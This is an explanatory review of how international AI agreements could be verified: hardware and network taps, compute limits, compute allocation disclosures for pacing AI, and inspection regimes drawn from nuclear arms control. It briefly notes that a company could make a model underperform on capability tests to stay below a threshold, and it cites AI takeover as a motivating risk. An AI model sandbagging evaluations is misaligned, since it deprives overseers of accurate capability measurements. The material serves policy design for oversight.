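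Work on AI systems themselves is at an earlier stage. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with British government funding to build software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that the company SF-Tensor is translating the rules of PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, into a form that a proof checker can use. Engineers could then prove what a certified program does, which could make workload certificates more informative. For hardware, *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) examined only the module that receives configuration requests in an open-source AI chip design.

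RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a facility that would protect models from the most advanced state attackers. It would use formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance and for the protocols that link separate parts of the system. It would also have minimal, purpose-built features, strict separation between those parts, and one-way data links. As a result, its connectivity would be limited and its software fixed. A verification cluster could borrow much of this design, which aims to protect models from outside attackers, but it would also need to protect the Verifier from the facility's owner.

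Formal verification can prove that a chip's design has certain properties, but not that the factory built that design. If someone alters the dopants during manufacturing, the chip may not have the proven properties. A proof also covers only the properties in its statement, so a circuit with provably correct outputs could still leak a secret through its power draw. Formal verification is therefore most useful for ruling out accidental flaws and malicious code, and it must be combined with checks on manufacturing.

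### Simpler devices that states can add later

Off-chip devices avoid the need to make an advanced AI chip trustworthy. Baker and colleagues point out that engineers could fit them to existing chips and design them mainly for security. A network tap that only hashes data can use fixed circuits, with no software to attack. Cankaya wants such equipment to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, ideally less than 1 percent. Similar taps are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt.

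Two rivals would still find it hard to trust a tap, because it needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn pulses of light into bits. So Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Each side checks the other's devices with passive optical splitters. In a common type, the glass cores of two fibers are fused, so light entering one fiber comes out of both. A splitter has no power supply and no logic, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. Either side could remove one at a moment's notice and take it to a laboratory.

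The hashes travel from the Prover's data center to the Verifier in four steps:

1. The Verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hashes along a fiber.
2. A splitter gives the Prover a copy. The Prover has the original traffic, so it can calculate the correct hashes and check that the processor sent nothing else.
3. The processor could still hide a message in the timing or shape of the light pulses. The signal therefore passes through the Prover's own device, which converts it to electricity and sends it on as new light, on a fixed schedule.
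4. The Prover's device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Verifier's processor, which compares it with what it sent.

If information should flow only one way, such as when the Verifier sends its challenges, the link can have a laser at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end.

To cheat, the Prover would have to make the Verifier's processor produce false hashes that also passed later challenges. Disabling the processor would not be enough, because the missing hashes would raise an alarm.

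### How two rivals flip a coin

The gateway also needs random numbers for the packet headers, and the two sides have to generate them together so that neither can use them to signal. Suppose they need a random number of four bits:

1. The Prover secretly picks 0110 and the Verifier picks 1100. Each adds a long string of random characters to its number, hashes the result and sends the hash to the other.
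2. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its number and the extra characters. The other side hashes them again to check that they match.
3. They combine the numbers with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. The result is 1010.

If the Verifier picks at random, its 16 possible numbers are equally likely, and each leads to a different result whatever the Prover picked, so all 16 results are equally likely. The same holds if only the Prover picks at random, so one honest side is enough. The hashes keep either side from waiting to see the other's number and then choosing its own to get the result it wants. Without the extra characters, anyone could work out a hashed number by hashing all 16 and looking for a match.

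The side that reveals last still learns the result first, and can pretend that its device has failed if it dislikes the result. In a single coin flip with one retry allowed, this raises its chance of a favorable result from one half to three quarters. The two sides can limit this advantage by recording every failure and agreeing on how many they will tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues also have the gateway use the numbers in the order the two sides made them, so that neither side can pick a convenient one. Splitters let both sides confirm that the gateway put the right number in each packet.

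### What these designs still depend on

Nobody has built the complete gateway. A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues processed about 39 million bits per second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for one typical data center link. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at the full speed of such a link, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. But those researchers assumed that one party could trust the hardware, so the cross-checks still need testing. Engineers also have to find out whether passive splitters work reliably on the much faster links between AI chips, and how to raise an alarm securely when the two sides' processors produce different results.

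The gateway also relies on guards and sensors to stop data from leaving the building by any other route, including power lines and heat. Leaks matter most in the closed facility where the Verifier's machines handle the Prover's secrets, because a few leaked bits could be damaging. But that facility might fill only three server racks, so it would be much easier to guard than a whole data center.

Cross-checking also works poorly if the devices share a flaw, such as the same compromised component in two processors from rival countries. An earlier design called SAFER PATH divided work among many untrusted processors so that no single Trojan could control the result. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it tested cross-checking but not the benefit of different hardware.

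### Built-in features, added devices, or both?

| Approach | Use with chips already installed | What both states must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Only if the existing features are strong enough | The design, factory and secret keys of an advanced chip |
| FlexHEG | Strongest versions need new hardware around the chip | A simpler processor and its enclosure |
| Added devices with cross-checks | Yes | Glass fibers, other simple optical parts and physical security |

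Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust. Harack and colleagues also favor narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers, which they think states could have within a few years. Ansari would use existing counters where companies cooperate with their own regulators and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. Baker and colleagues want separate on-chip and off-chip layers, so that a state could not defeat verification by breaking just one.

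The case for added devices is stronger for a first agreement. They work with the chips that states already own, and they rely on guarding a building, which is a more familiar problem than the unsolved one of proving that a complex chip works as claimed. Built-in features would be a useful later addition, because a chip could certify work whose results never leave the data center, while a gateway at the edge records only what crosses it. States could introduce these features gradually, as long as they kept the other checks at full strength until the new features had survived serious attempts to break them.

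Even the gateway requires each state to have at least one processor it trusts. The United States and China can make simple chips at home, but many other countries cannot. Under Cankaya's rule, a country without a chip industry would have no trustworthy processor of its own, so it would have to rely on another state's. The neutral manufacturing inspectors that Ilhan and colleagues propose could especially help these countries.

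## How is a policy aim turned into a rule that can be checked?

A rule may fail to achieve its aim even if compliance is perfectly verified. For example, governments might ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to stop AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons, when a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could give the same help. A good rule has to cover the activities that create the danger and apply to something a Verifier can measure, but these requirements often conflict.

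### From aims to measurable properties

The methods in the previous sections can check compliance with a rule if its drafters can express it as a measurable property of models, data or code. Baker and colleagues do this for a range of hypothetical rules, and the table gives shortened versions.

| Aim | Rule | What the Verifier would check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test frontier models regularly for risks to international security | Results at agreed intervals of training compute or benchmark score |
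| Safer deployment | Use agreed safeguards when serving a frontier model | Inputs and outputs, such as whether filters blocked certain requests |
| Halt | Stop developing or widely deploying a model while its risks are unmanageable | Whether a stronger model with a suspect training history, or new output from the risky model, has appeared |
| Disclosure | Publish the training compute of all frontier models | Model design and training data, which determine the compute |
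| Benefit-sharing | Give other countries access to a particular model, or to one's best model | Whether the outputs come from that model, and whether the developer has a better one |
| Military limits | Restrict frontier models specialized for military purposes | Training data, such as data about weapons |

A halt on developing a model can be checked by looking for what further training would produce. No instrument can measure whether people obey the instruction to stop, but the Verifier can look for new weights, better test scores and a training record that leads back to the halted model.

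For disclosure, the Verifier can use the common approximation that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Verifier that has confirmed the design and the dataset can therefore check the published figure.

Small changes in wording can make a rule much harder to check. If a state promises access to a particular model, the Verifier only has to confirm that the answers come from that model. If the state promises access to its best model, the Verifier also has to establish that the state has no better one, which means looking for hidden data centers.

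### Aims that resist translation

Rules that allow no exceptions can be hard to check. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing power. Other aims concern organizations, such as a company's ownership or its general cybersecurity. Whistleblowers might help verify these, but testing the model would not.

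Benefit-sharing also depends on promises about the future. Harack and colleagues point out that a country that relies on foreign AI services needs to know that the supplier will not cut it off. Technical checks can show which model is in use today, but continued access depends on political commitments.

Harack and colleagues expect rules on deployment to be harder to verify than rules on development, partly because the same output can be legal or illegal depending on who uses it. For example, a list of flaws in a program could help a security tester fix them or a criminal exploit them. The Verifier would therefore need to know about the users, whose requests are more private than most training records. A few requests might also be enough to design a weapon, and random sampling would probably miss them.

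Mobile devices that carry their own AI, especially weapons, are the hardest case of all. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so states have strong reasons to refuse inspections. Harack and colleagues examine several things a state might try to prove about an autonomous weapon:

- **The AI cannot fire it.** Inspectors could examine the hardware to confirm this. The owner could still have a remote computer send the signal to fire, although the weapon would then depend on a link that an enemy might jam.
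- **It is too weak for full autonomy.** The weapon might lack the necessary computing power, memory or electricity.
- **It runs an approved model.** The owner could install different software after the inspectors leave. Preventing this would require hardware that nobody is known to have built.
- **Its owner used it legally.** The weapon could record its actions and send out hashes of the records, which the owner would open after the war. On a mission lasting months, it might not have room for all the data.

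They think states could prove they were complying with limits on firing controls or computing power, but doubt that states would tolerate the inspections required. They think legal use would be the hardest to prove. International discussions have shifted from technical limits toward whether a weapon stays within a responsible chain of human command. That may be closer to what governments care about, but it is harder to express as a property of a model.

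Baker and colleagues list military limits that cover only frontier models, but they acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military uses. A state could therefore comply fully and still build the weapons that worry its neighbors.

### Why compute limits decay

A limit on training compute is easy to state, but it permits more capable models every year because developers find algorithms that achieve the same performance with less computing. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what would originally have taken

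C × gᵗ

If training efficiency doubles every year, then three years into a treaty, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. States would have to lower the limit to an eighth of its original level to keep the same models out of reach.

| Years after signing | What 10²⁶ FLOP achieves, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Limit that keeps the same models out of reach | H100s needed to reach the lowered limit in 90 days |
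|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |

A multiplier that doubles every year may grow too slowly. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, the multiplier after three years is about 23 instead of 8. Across the range, it runs from 6 to almost 150. The rate may have changed since 2023, because AI systems now do part of the research.

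Better chips, by contrast, reduce the number of chips needed to reach a limit in FLOP, without changing what the limit permits. In the last row of the table, 1,000 chips, each four times as fast as an H100, could replace the 4,000 H100s. With the safety buffer described earlier, each check would then have to detect a group of 250 chips. A limit that is lowered as dangerous AI comes to need less compute therefore becomes harder to verify every year.

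Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of high-end chips moves in the opposite direction. They avoid naming a current chip because today's industrial hardware may later be consumer hardware. As chips improve, the threshold therefore rises in FLOP and roughly follows the frontier, and models as capable as today's best will eventually fall below it.

Harack and colleagues recommend that any agreement include provisions for rapid revision. They add that the right limit could also rise if research showed that only much larger models are dangerous. A limit would be difficult to revise if it depended on how a data center had arranged its chips.

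States also have to agree on what to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities could create loopholes in laws that depend on thresholds. For example, suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate training data with an older model and another 6 × 10²⁵ to train a new one. The developer exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if the rule counts the data generation. But if the rule also counted safety tests, developers would have a reason to run fewer of them. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to reduce gaming without discouraging such precautions.

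### Blunt rules and precise rules

Harack and colleagues describe possible rules against very large models, ranging from blunt to precise. A blunt rule could restrict how a data center connects its chips, as in the cap on traffic between groups of chips described earlier. Inspectors would learn almost nothing secret, but the restriction would also slow permitted work, and a determined state could still train a forbidden model at greater cost. A precise rule could apply only to the forbidden runs and leave everything else at full speed, but the Verifier would need to know much more about what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues think an outright ban is probably impossible with blunt rules but may be workable with precise ones.

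The proposals for pacing AI development involve the same choice. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Nobody can measure that delay directly, since it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project (an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development), instead proposes measuring how companies divide their compute.

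### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Under this proposal, known as VCAD, each company would regularly report what share of its compute goes to improving its models, serving customers, safety research and other uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

1. The company logs every workload, with its chip-hours, type of chip and time. For research, it also records the owner, code, datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents that the work started. For customers' requests, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It keeps the text itself unless the customer has opted out of data retention.
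2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100.
3. AI systems and people classify each workload as capabilities work or something else. Anything that helps to improve capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company estimates idle time separately.
4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.

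The table shows the two example disclosures that Larsen and Dean (2026) included when they posted the proposal on the project's blog. The numbers are illustrative.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
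| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows, which cover capabilities work, total 66 percent of compute without pacing and 20 percent with it, a cut of about 70 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They say a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable agreement.

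A percentage cap also allows more research as a company's total compute grows. If the total doubles every year, 20 percent of it after two years equals 80 percent of the original total, which is more than the 66 percent the company used before pacing began. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but an agreement meant to hold research at a fixed level would need an absolute limit or a percentage cap that kept falling.

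Lifland argues that companies would need VCAD for almost any kind of pacing short of switching off the chips. One proposal would make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. To check this, an auditor has to know that none of the company's chips are running the new model early. A company could deceive the auditor about the workloads the auditor can see, or run forbidden work on chips the auditor can't see. The framework of Baker and colleagues covers the same two problems at the larger scale of states, calling them false declarations and undeclared computing.

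Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is not enough. Researchers would keep discovering better algorithms during the delay, and this "software overhang" could produce a sudden jump when training resumed. Rivals could also steal the unused discoveries. Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments. Companies have shown some interest in the idea. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development and reports the company's own figures. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

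### What counts as capabilities research?

VCAD depends on distinguishing capabilities work from safety research, which researchers find hard to do. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be safety research, but it also makes the model more useful. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

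A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all three tests. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to use compute for safety research and for serving models to the public, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They accept that their definition will sometimes misclassify a project, and would rather restrict harmless work than allow capabilities research. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would drop some of the exemptions for safety work and product development.

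The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, avoids much of the need to classify research by purpose. It suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the published share for capabilities research would be paying for work that its competitors could use, so auditors could mostly check whether the work was published, without judging its purpose. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best code, because publishing the results would reveal it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent for published safety research and raise it if the arrangement worked.

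Whether the extra compute for safety comes from capabilities research may matter less than these proposals assume. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that could take it from either research or customers. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking it from customers early on reduced the chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety compute reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If the results hold, a rule should focus on the amount of safety research, and auditors would still have to identify that research.

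### How large could the error be?

Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about companies misclassifying capabilities research and having work done on outside compute. Neither requires an outright lie, since staff under pressure to meet a target can gradually stretch the categories. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, which would block two ways of evading the limit.

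The published sample of projects offers some protection against misclassification. If 10 percent of the compute classed as non-capabilities work were capabilities work, 30 projects chosen in proportion to their compute would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.9³⁰). At 2 percent, the chance is 45 percent per disclosure, but the cumulative chance rises quickly over several months. This protection depends on readers being able to recognize a false entry from a description the company wrote itself.

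Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is a projection for a future system, not a measured error rate. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 20 percent for capabilities work might really use 26 percent, which is still far below 66 percent. But the August proposal would leave only 5 percent for capabilities research, and the same error could allow 11 percent, more than double the cap, so a tighter cap requires a more accurate audit. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

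An agreement between states would need stronger evidence than a company's logs. The AI Futures Project expects auditors with extensive access to be enough within the United States, but thinks an international version would need hardware such as network taps.

### Pacing only when a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress (IFP) says "pacing" could mean many different policies, and proposes an if-then definition. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to safety work, to making society more resilient, or to spreading existing AI more widely. Progress under this kind of pacing might still be much faster than it is today.

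IFP's main argument for making the rule conditional is that nobody knows how much automation will speed up AI research or how dangerous that will be. Slowing down too early could delay new medicines and economic growth. Conditions also make compromise easier, since people who doubt that rapid acceleration is possible can accept a rule they expect never to take effect.

The AI Futures Project gives reasons for acting earlier. By the time everyone agrees that AI has fully automated software engineering, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, and the government may have changed its mind about slowing down. Early pacing also lets companies and auditors practice. The project's staff disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be worthwhile yet.

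IFP's definition is also harder to verify than a constant cap. To check whether the threshold has been reached, the Verifier has to measure what unreleased models can do, and a company could make a model underperform to stay below it. If the threshold has been reached, the Verifier also has to confirm that the compute moved, which requires much the same accounting as VCAD. A government could therefore start building that accounting before it decides which definition to adopt.

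A rule that limits risk directly would track the danger even more closely. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal and gives the example of independent assessors holding each company to an average of about 1 percent existential risk per month. Three companies at that level would together reach a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in about 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹), which shows how dangerous the project expects the period to be. Such a rule would reward companies for choosing safer methods, while a compute cap restricts safe and reckless research equally. But the assessors would have to rely on judgment, so companies could pressure them, and a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked. A breach would also be harder to prove than a breach of a compute cap.

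### Is a halt the only rule that can be checked?

A complete halt avoids most of these difficulties. Nobody has to separate safety from capabilities or estimate a model's risk, and inspectors only have to confirm with a power meter that the chips are off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training signed today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better verification tools would allow them to be turned back on. The AI Futures Project similarly expects that, without preparation, countries might have to switch off the large majority of their AI chips for a time.

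Defenders of more precise rules reply that such a halt would cost too much. Harack and colleagues call switching off or destroying chips extremely costly and don't pursue that option. IFP warns that a real incident might frighten the public into demanding something equally drastic, such as a ban on data centers. That risk is one reason to prepare better options now.

A milder halt would stop training but let companies keep serving customers. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a first step within the United States, with all compute going to outside customers. This is simpler to enforce than a split between several uses, but harder than checking that no power is being used. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers were genuine and that companies were not saving the outputs as training data for later. People could also keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

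Even a complete halt would require states to search for hidden data centers, and a secret project would gain more if everyone else had stopped. If the agreement collapsed, chip owners could immediately use all their idle chips to advance AI capabilities, and the AI Futures Project warns that development could then be very fast. The longer a halt lasts, the more idle chips may accumulate, unless the agreement also limits chip production.

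## Who would verify, and what happens when a check fails?

Someone has to interpret the evidence from the checks described so far. If a power reading doesn't match a declaration, the cause may be a forbidden training run or a faulty meter, and the people who choose between these explanations may work for a rival government. An agreement therefore has to settle who inspects, what they may see, and what happens after a suspicious result.

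### Rivals, an international body or a third country

Two states can inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) did under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024), a study of five international security agreements, describes the arrangement. Each side sent its own inspectors, and a joint commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts handled disputes in confidence. The commission decided by consensus, so the accused side could block any finding. For AI, direct inspection would reveal a state's secrets only to its rival, but the rival could make the most use of them.

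An international body could cover many countries, including those that only host data centers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice to a site that another member suspects, and the inspected state cannot refuse. With the same power, an AI inspectorate could probably reach a hidden data center before anyone could remove thousands of chips, though not before they could erase the data on them.

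Third countries could also help with verification. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that Australia help build and run it. Because Australia has no frontier AI companies, its inspectors would have no domestic company to favor, and Australia would have no frontier program that could use stolen secrets. The article acknowledges that Beijing would not see a US ally as neutral, so it recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body. A country without frontier companies may also have few people who can assess frontier training code.

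| Verifier | Access it could have | Who decides whether a violation occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Its own devices at the edge of data centers, its own machines in a closed facility, visits at short notice | Each state for itself, after talks in a joint commission |
| International body | Confidential declarations, chip inventories, pass-or-fail results, visits to suspicious sites | A board of member states |
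| Third country | Pass-or-fail results, visits that both rivals approve, trials of equipment in its own data centers | The parties, using the third country's report |

States could combine these arrangements. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US-Chinese agreement under which each side must declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrow reports of chip use with chip inventories and request a controlled visit if something looked wrong. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also centers on the United States and China, which would lead a wider coalition.

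Some of the work doesn't need a new institution. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI counterparts and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a public database of AI news, research, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating. A confidential, itemized list of the hardware in every data center gets a low rating, because only a central body with legal powers could demand it. But the hardware list is the tool a Verifier most needs, since a database of published information would mostly help inspectors decide where to look.

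### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The IAEA reports its findings to a board of 35 member states but does not punish violations itself. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear program. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its program and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept complying at first but reduced its compliance as US sanctions tightened.

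Separating fact-finding from punishment would be useful for AI too, because states that disagree about sanctions can still accept the same facts. But the Security Council could not act against the United States or China, the leading AI powers, because each can veto its resolutions. If one cheated, the other would have to rely on its own responses, such as restarting its AI program or restricting trade.

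In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns that AI researchers often fail to distinguish between two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian. Arms control treaties let states check each other's weapons or tests. A US-Chinese limit on training runs would belong to the second kind, while the IAEA is a better model for supervising commercial data centers in many countries.

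START inspections were more intrusive than most of the IAEA's work. Under the first treaty, inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and could examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. The gateway described earlier applies the same idea by fingerprinting all traffic leaving a data center. Physical exit checks would be harder for AI than for missiles, because a drive holding a model's weights fits in a pocket. Periodic visits would also reveal less, because a chip can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in seconds.

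New START shows that a working verification system can end for reasons unrelated to its technology. Russia halted inspections under the treaty in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of a violation in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries promised to respect the limits, but confirming that they did became harder. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to Global Security Review. A 90-day AI training run could be completed in the five months between the halt and the accusation. An AI agreement would need devices that keep recording during a dispute, and a short deadline for restoring access.

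The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a more encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. For the experiment, each invited the other's scientists to its test site to measure one. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990.

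Rivals can therefore test equipment together at highly sensitive sites before they agree on how to use it. In an AI version, each side might install a network tap and a power meter in one of the other's data centers while it runs only public models. The comparison is weaker for the measurements themselves, because the scientists in 1988 had to estimate one number, the size of an explosion, while a Verifier of AI has to learn something about secret code and data.

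### How certain does verification have to be?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed some inspections, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests. Each number reflected a government's judgment of how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

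Suppose, for illustration, that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and recognize any test site they visit, three inspections have about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have about a 55 percent chance. In the two-state example from the first section, only the 55 percent chance would deter cheating, though 28 percent could be enough with a heavier penalty. Governments have to decide which chance of detection is adequate, because that can't be determined from statistics alone.

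A verifier of an AI agreement would face the same choice with fewer leads. Seismographs gave inspectors a list of tremors to investigate, but a hidden training run may produce no signal that reaches another country.

Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real uncertainty. Daley describes how a state could muffle a nuclear test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. Critics of a test ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters pointed to the difficulty and the risk of being caught. The power measurements described earlier leave room for a similar argument. Critics of a treaty would cite the most work that could theoretically be hidden, while supporters would cite the much smaller amount that researchers managed to hide.

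Panda and McKeon advise against planning verification around worst cases. They think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, puts more weight on equipment, arguing that nuclear limits came about "largely because of technology" that let adversaries check each other's promises. The 1963 test ban treaty gives some support to both views. It left out the tests that were hardest to detect, so the instruments mattered, but the same instruments might have supported a complete ban if governments had tolerated more doubt.

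Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI systems that find forbidden training runs in monitoring data can also work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's spare computing capacity from the same data. A state that fears this will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics in the other country then demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. The argument is plausible, but Daley bases it on an analysis of incentives, without evidence from an AI agreement. The effect depends on how much the data reveal, so designs that release only a pass or fail result should weaken it.

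The IAEA gets much of its confidence from combining sources. As Krawec explains, its analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with outside information such as news, scientific papers and reports from other states. No single source has to be conclusive, but analysts have to decide what to do when sources conflict.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a check detects 90 percent of violations and gives a false alarm at 2 percent of honest sites. If 1 percent of sites are breaking the rules, then among 1,000 sites the check will flag 9 of the 10 violators and about 20 of the 990 honest sites. An alarm therefore has only a 31 percent chance of being right. In general, if b is the share of sites in violation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

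db / (db + f(1 − b))

A second check of equal quality makes a large difference if its errors are independent of the first.

| Share of sites in violation | Chance of a violation after one alarm | Chance of a violation after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 31% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 67% |

When deterrence works, violations become rarer, so each alarm is more likely to be false. Repeating the same measurement may not help, because a badly calibrated meter will probably give the same wrong reading again. An inspector learns more by following up a power reading with interviews or reruns of declared jobs.

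The two governments may also start from different estimates of how likely cheating is. If the Verifier believes that its rival is cheating at 10 percent of its sites, an alarm at one site raises the Verifier's estimate for that site to 83 percent. The Prover, which knows that it is honest, sees the same alarm as a malfunction. An agreed procedure for handling alarms is useful because the two sides may never agree on the likelihood of cheating.

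### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. One such finding might be a power meter reading that suggests a data center with 10,000 chips did 8 percent more work in June than its owner declared.

1. **Clarification.** The Verifier asks for an explanation. The Prover might reply that some chips failed and that staff had to repeat several jobs, and supply the repair records. Arms control experience suggests that a permanent commission of experts helps to settle such questions.
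2. **Focused investigation.** If the records don't explain the gap, the Verifier checks this data center more closely. It might rerun 3,000 declared jobs instead of 300, to catch a much smaller share of false records. It could also interview more of the staff. The extra cost gives the Prover a reason to keep careful records in the first place.
3. **More intrusive checks.** With the Prover's cooperation, the tests could release more than a pass or a fail, and more people could read the confidential declarations. The Prover's own employees would go first. In the last resort, the Verifier's experts would read the code themselves, which would give up the secrecy that the rest of the scheme protects.
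4. **A precautionary pause.** In extreme cases, the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, 10,000 idle chips would cost $480,000 a day. A pause would show that no violation was continuing on those chips, but not that the Prover had no others.
5. **Partial penalties.** If doubt remains, the other parties could apply part of a penalty, or apply the full penalty with some probability. This is meant to deter a state from committing many small violations that are each easy to explain away.

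If every unresolved finding carried a 20 percent chance of the full penalty, a state with ten such findings would face an 89 percent chance of punishment, but an honest state with two unresolved false alarms would still face a 36 percent chance. Such penalties are therefore fair only if the earlier steps resolve nearly all false alarms.

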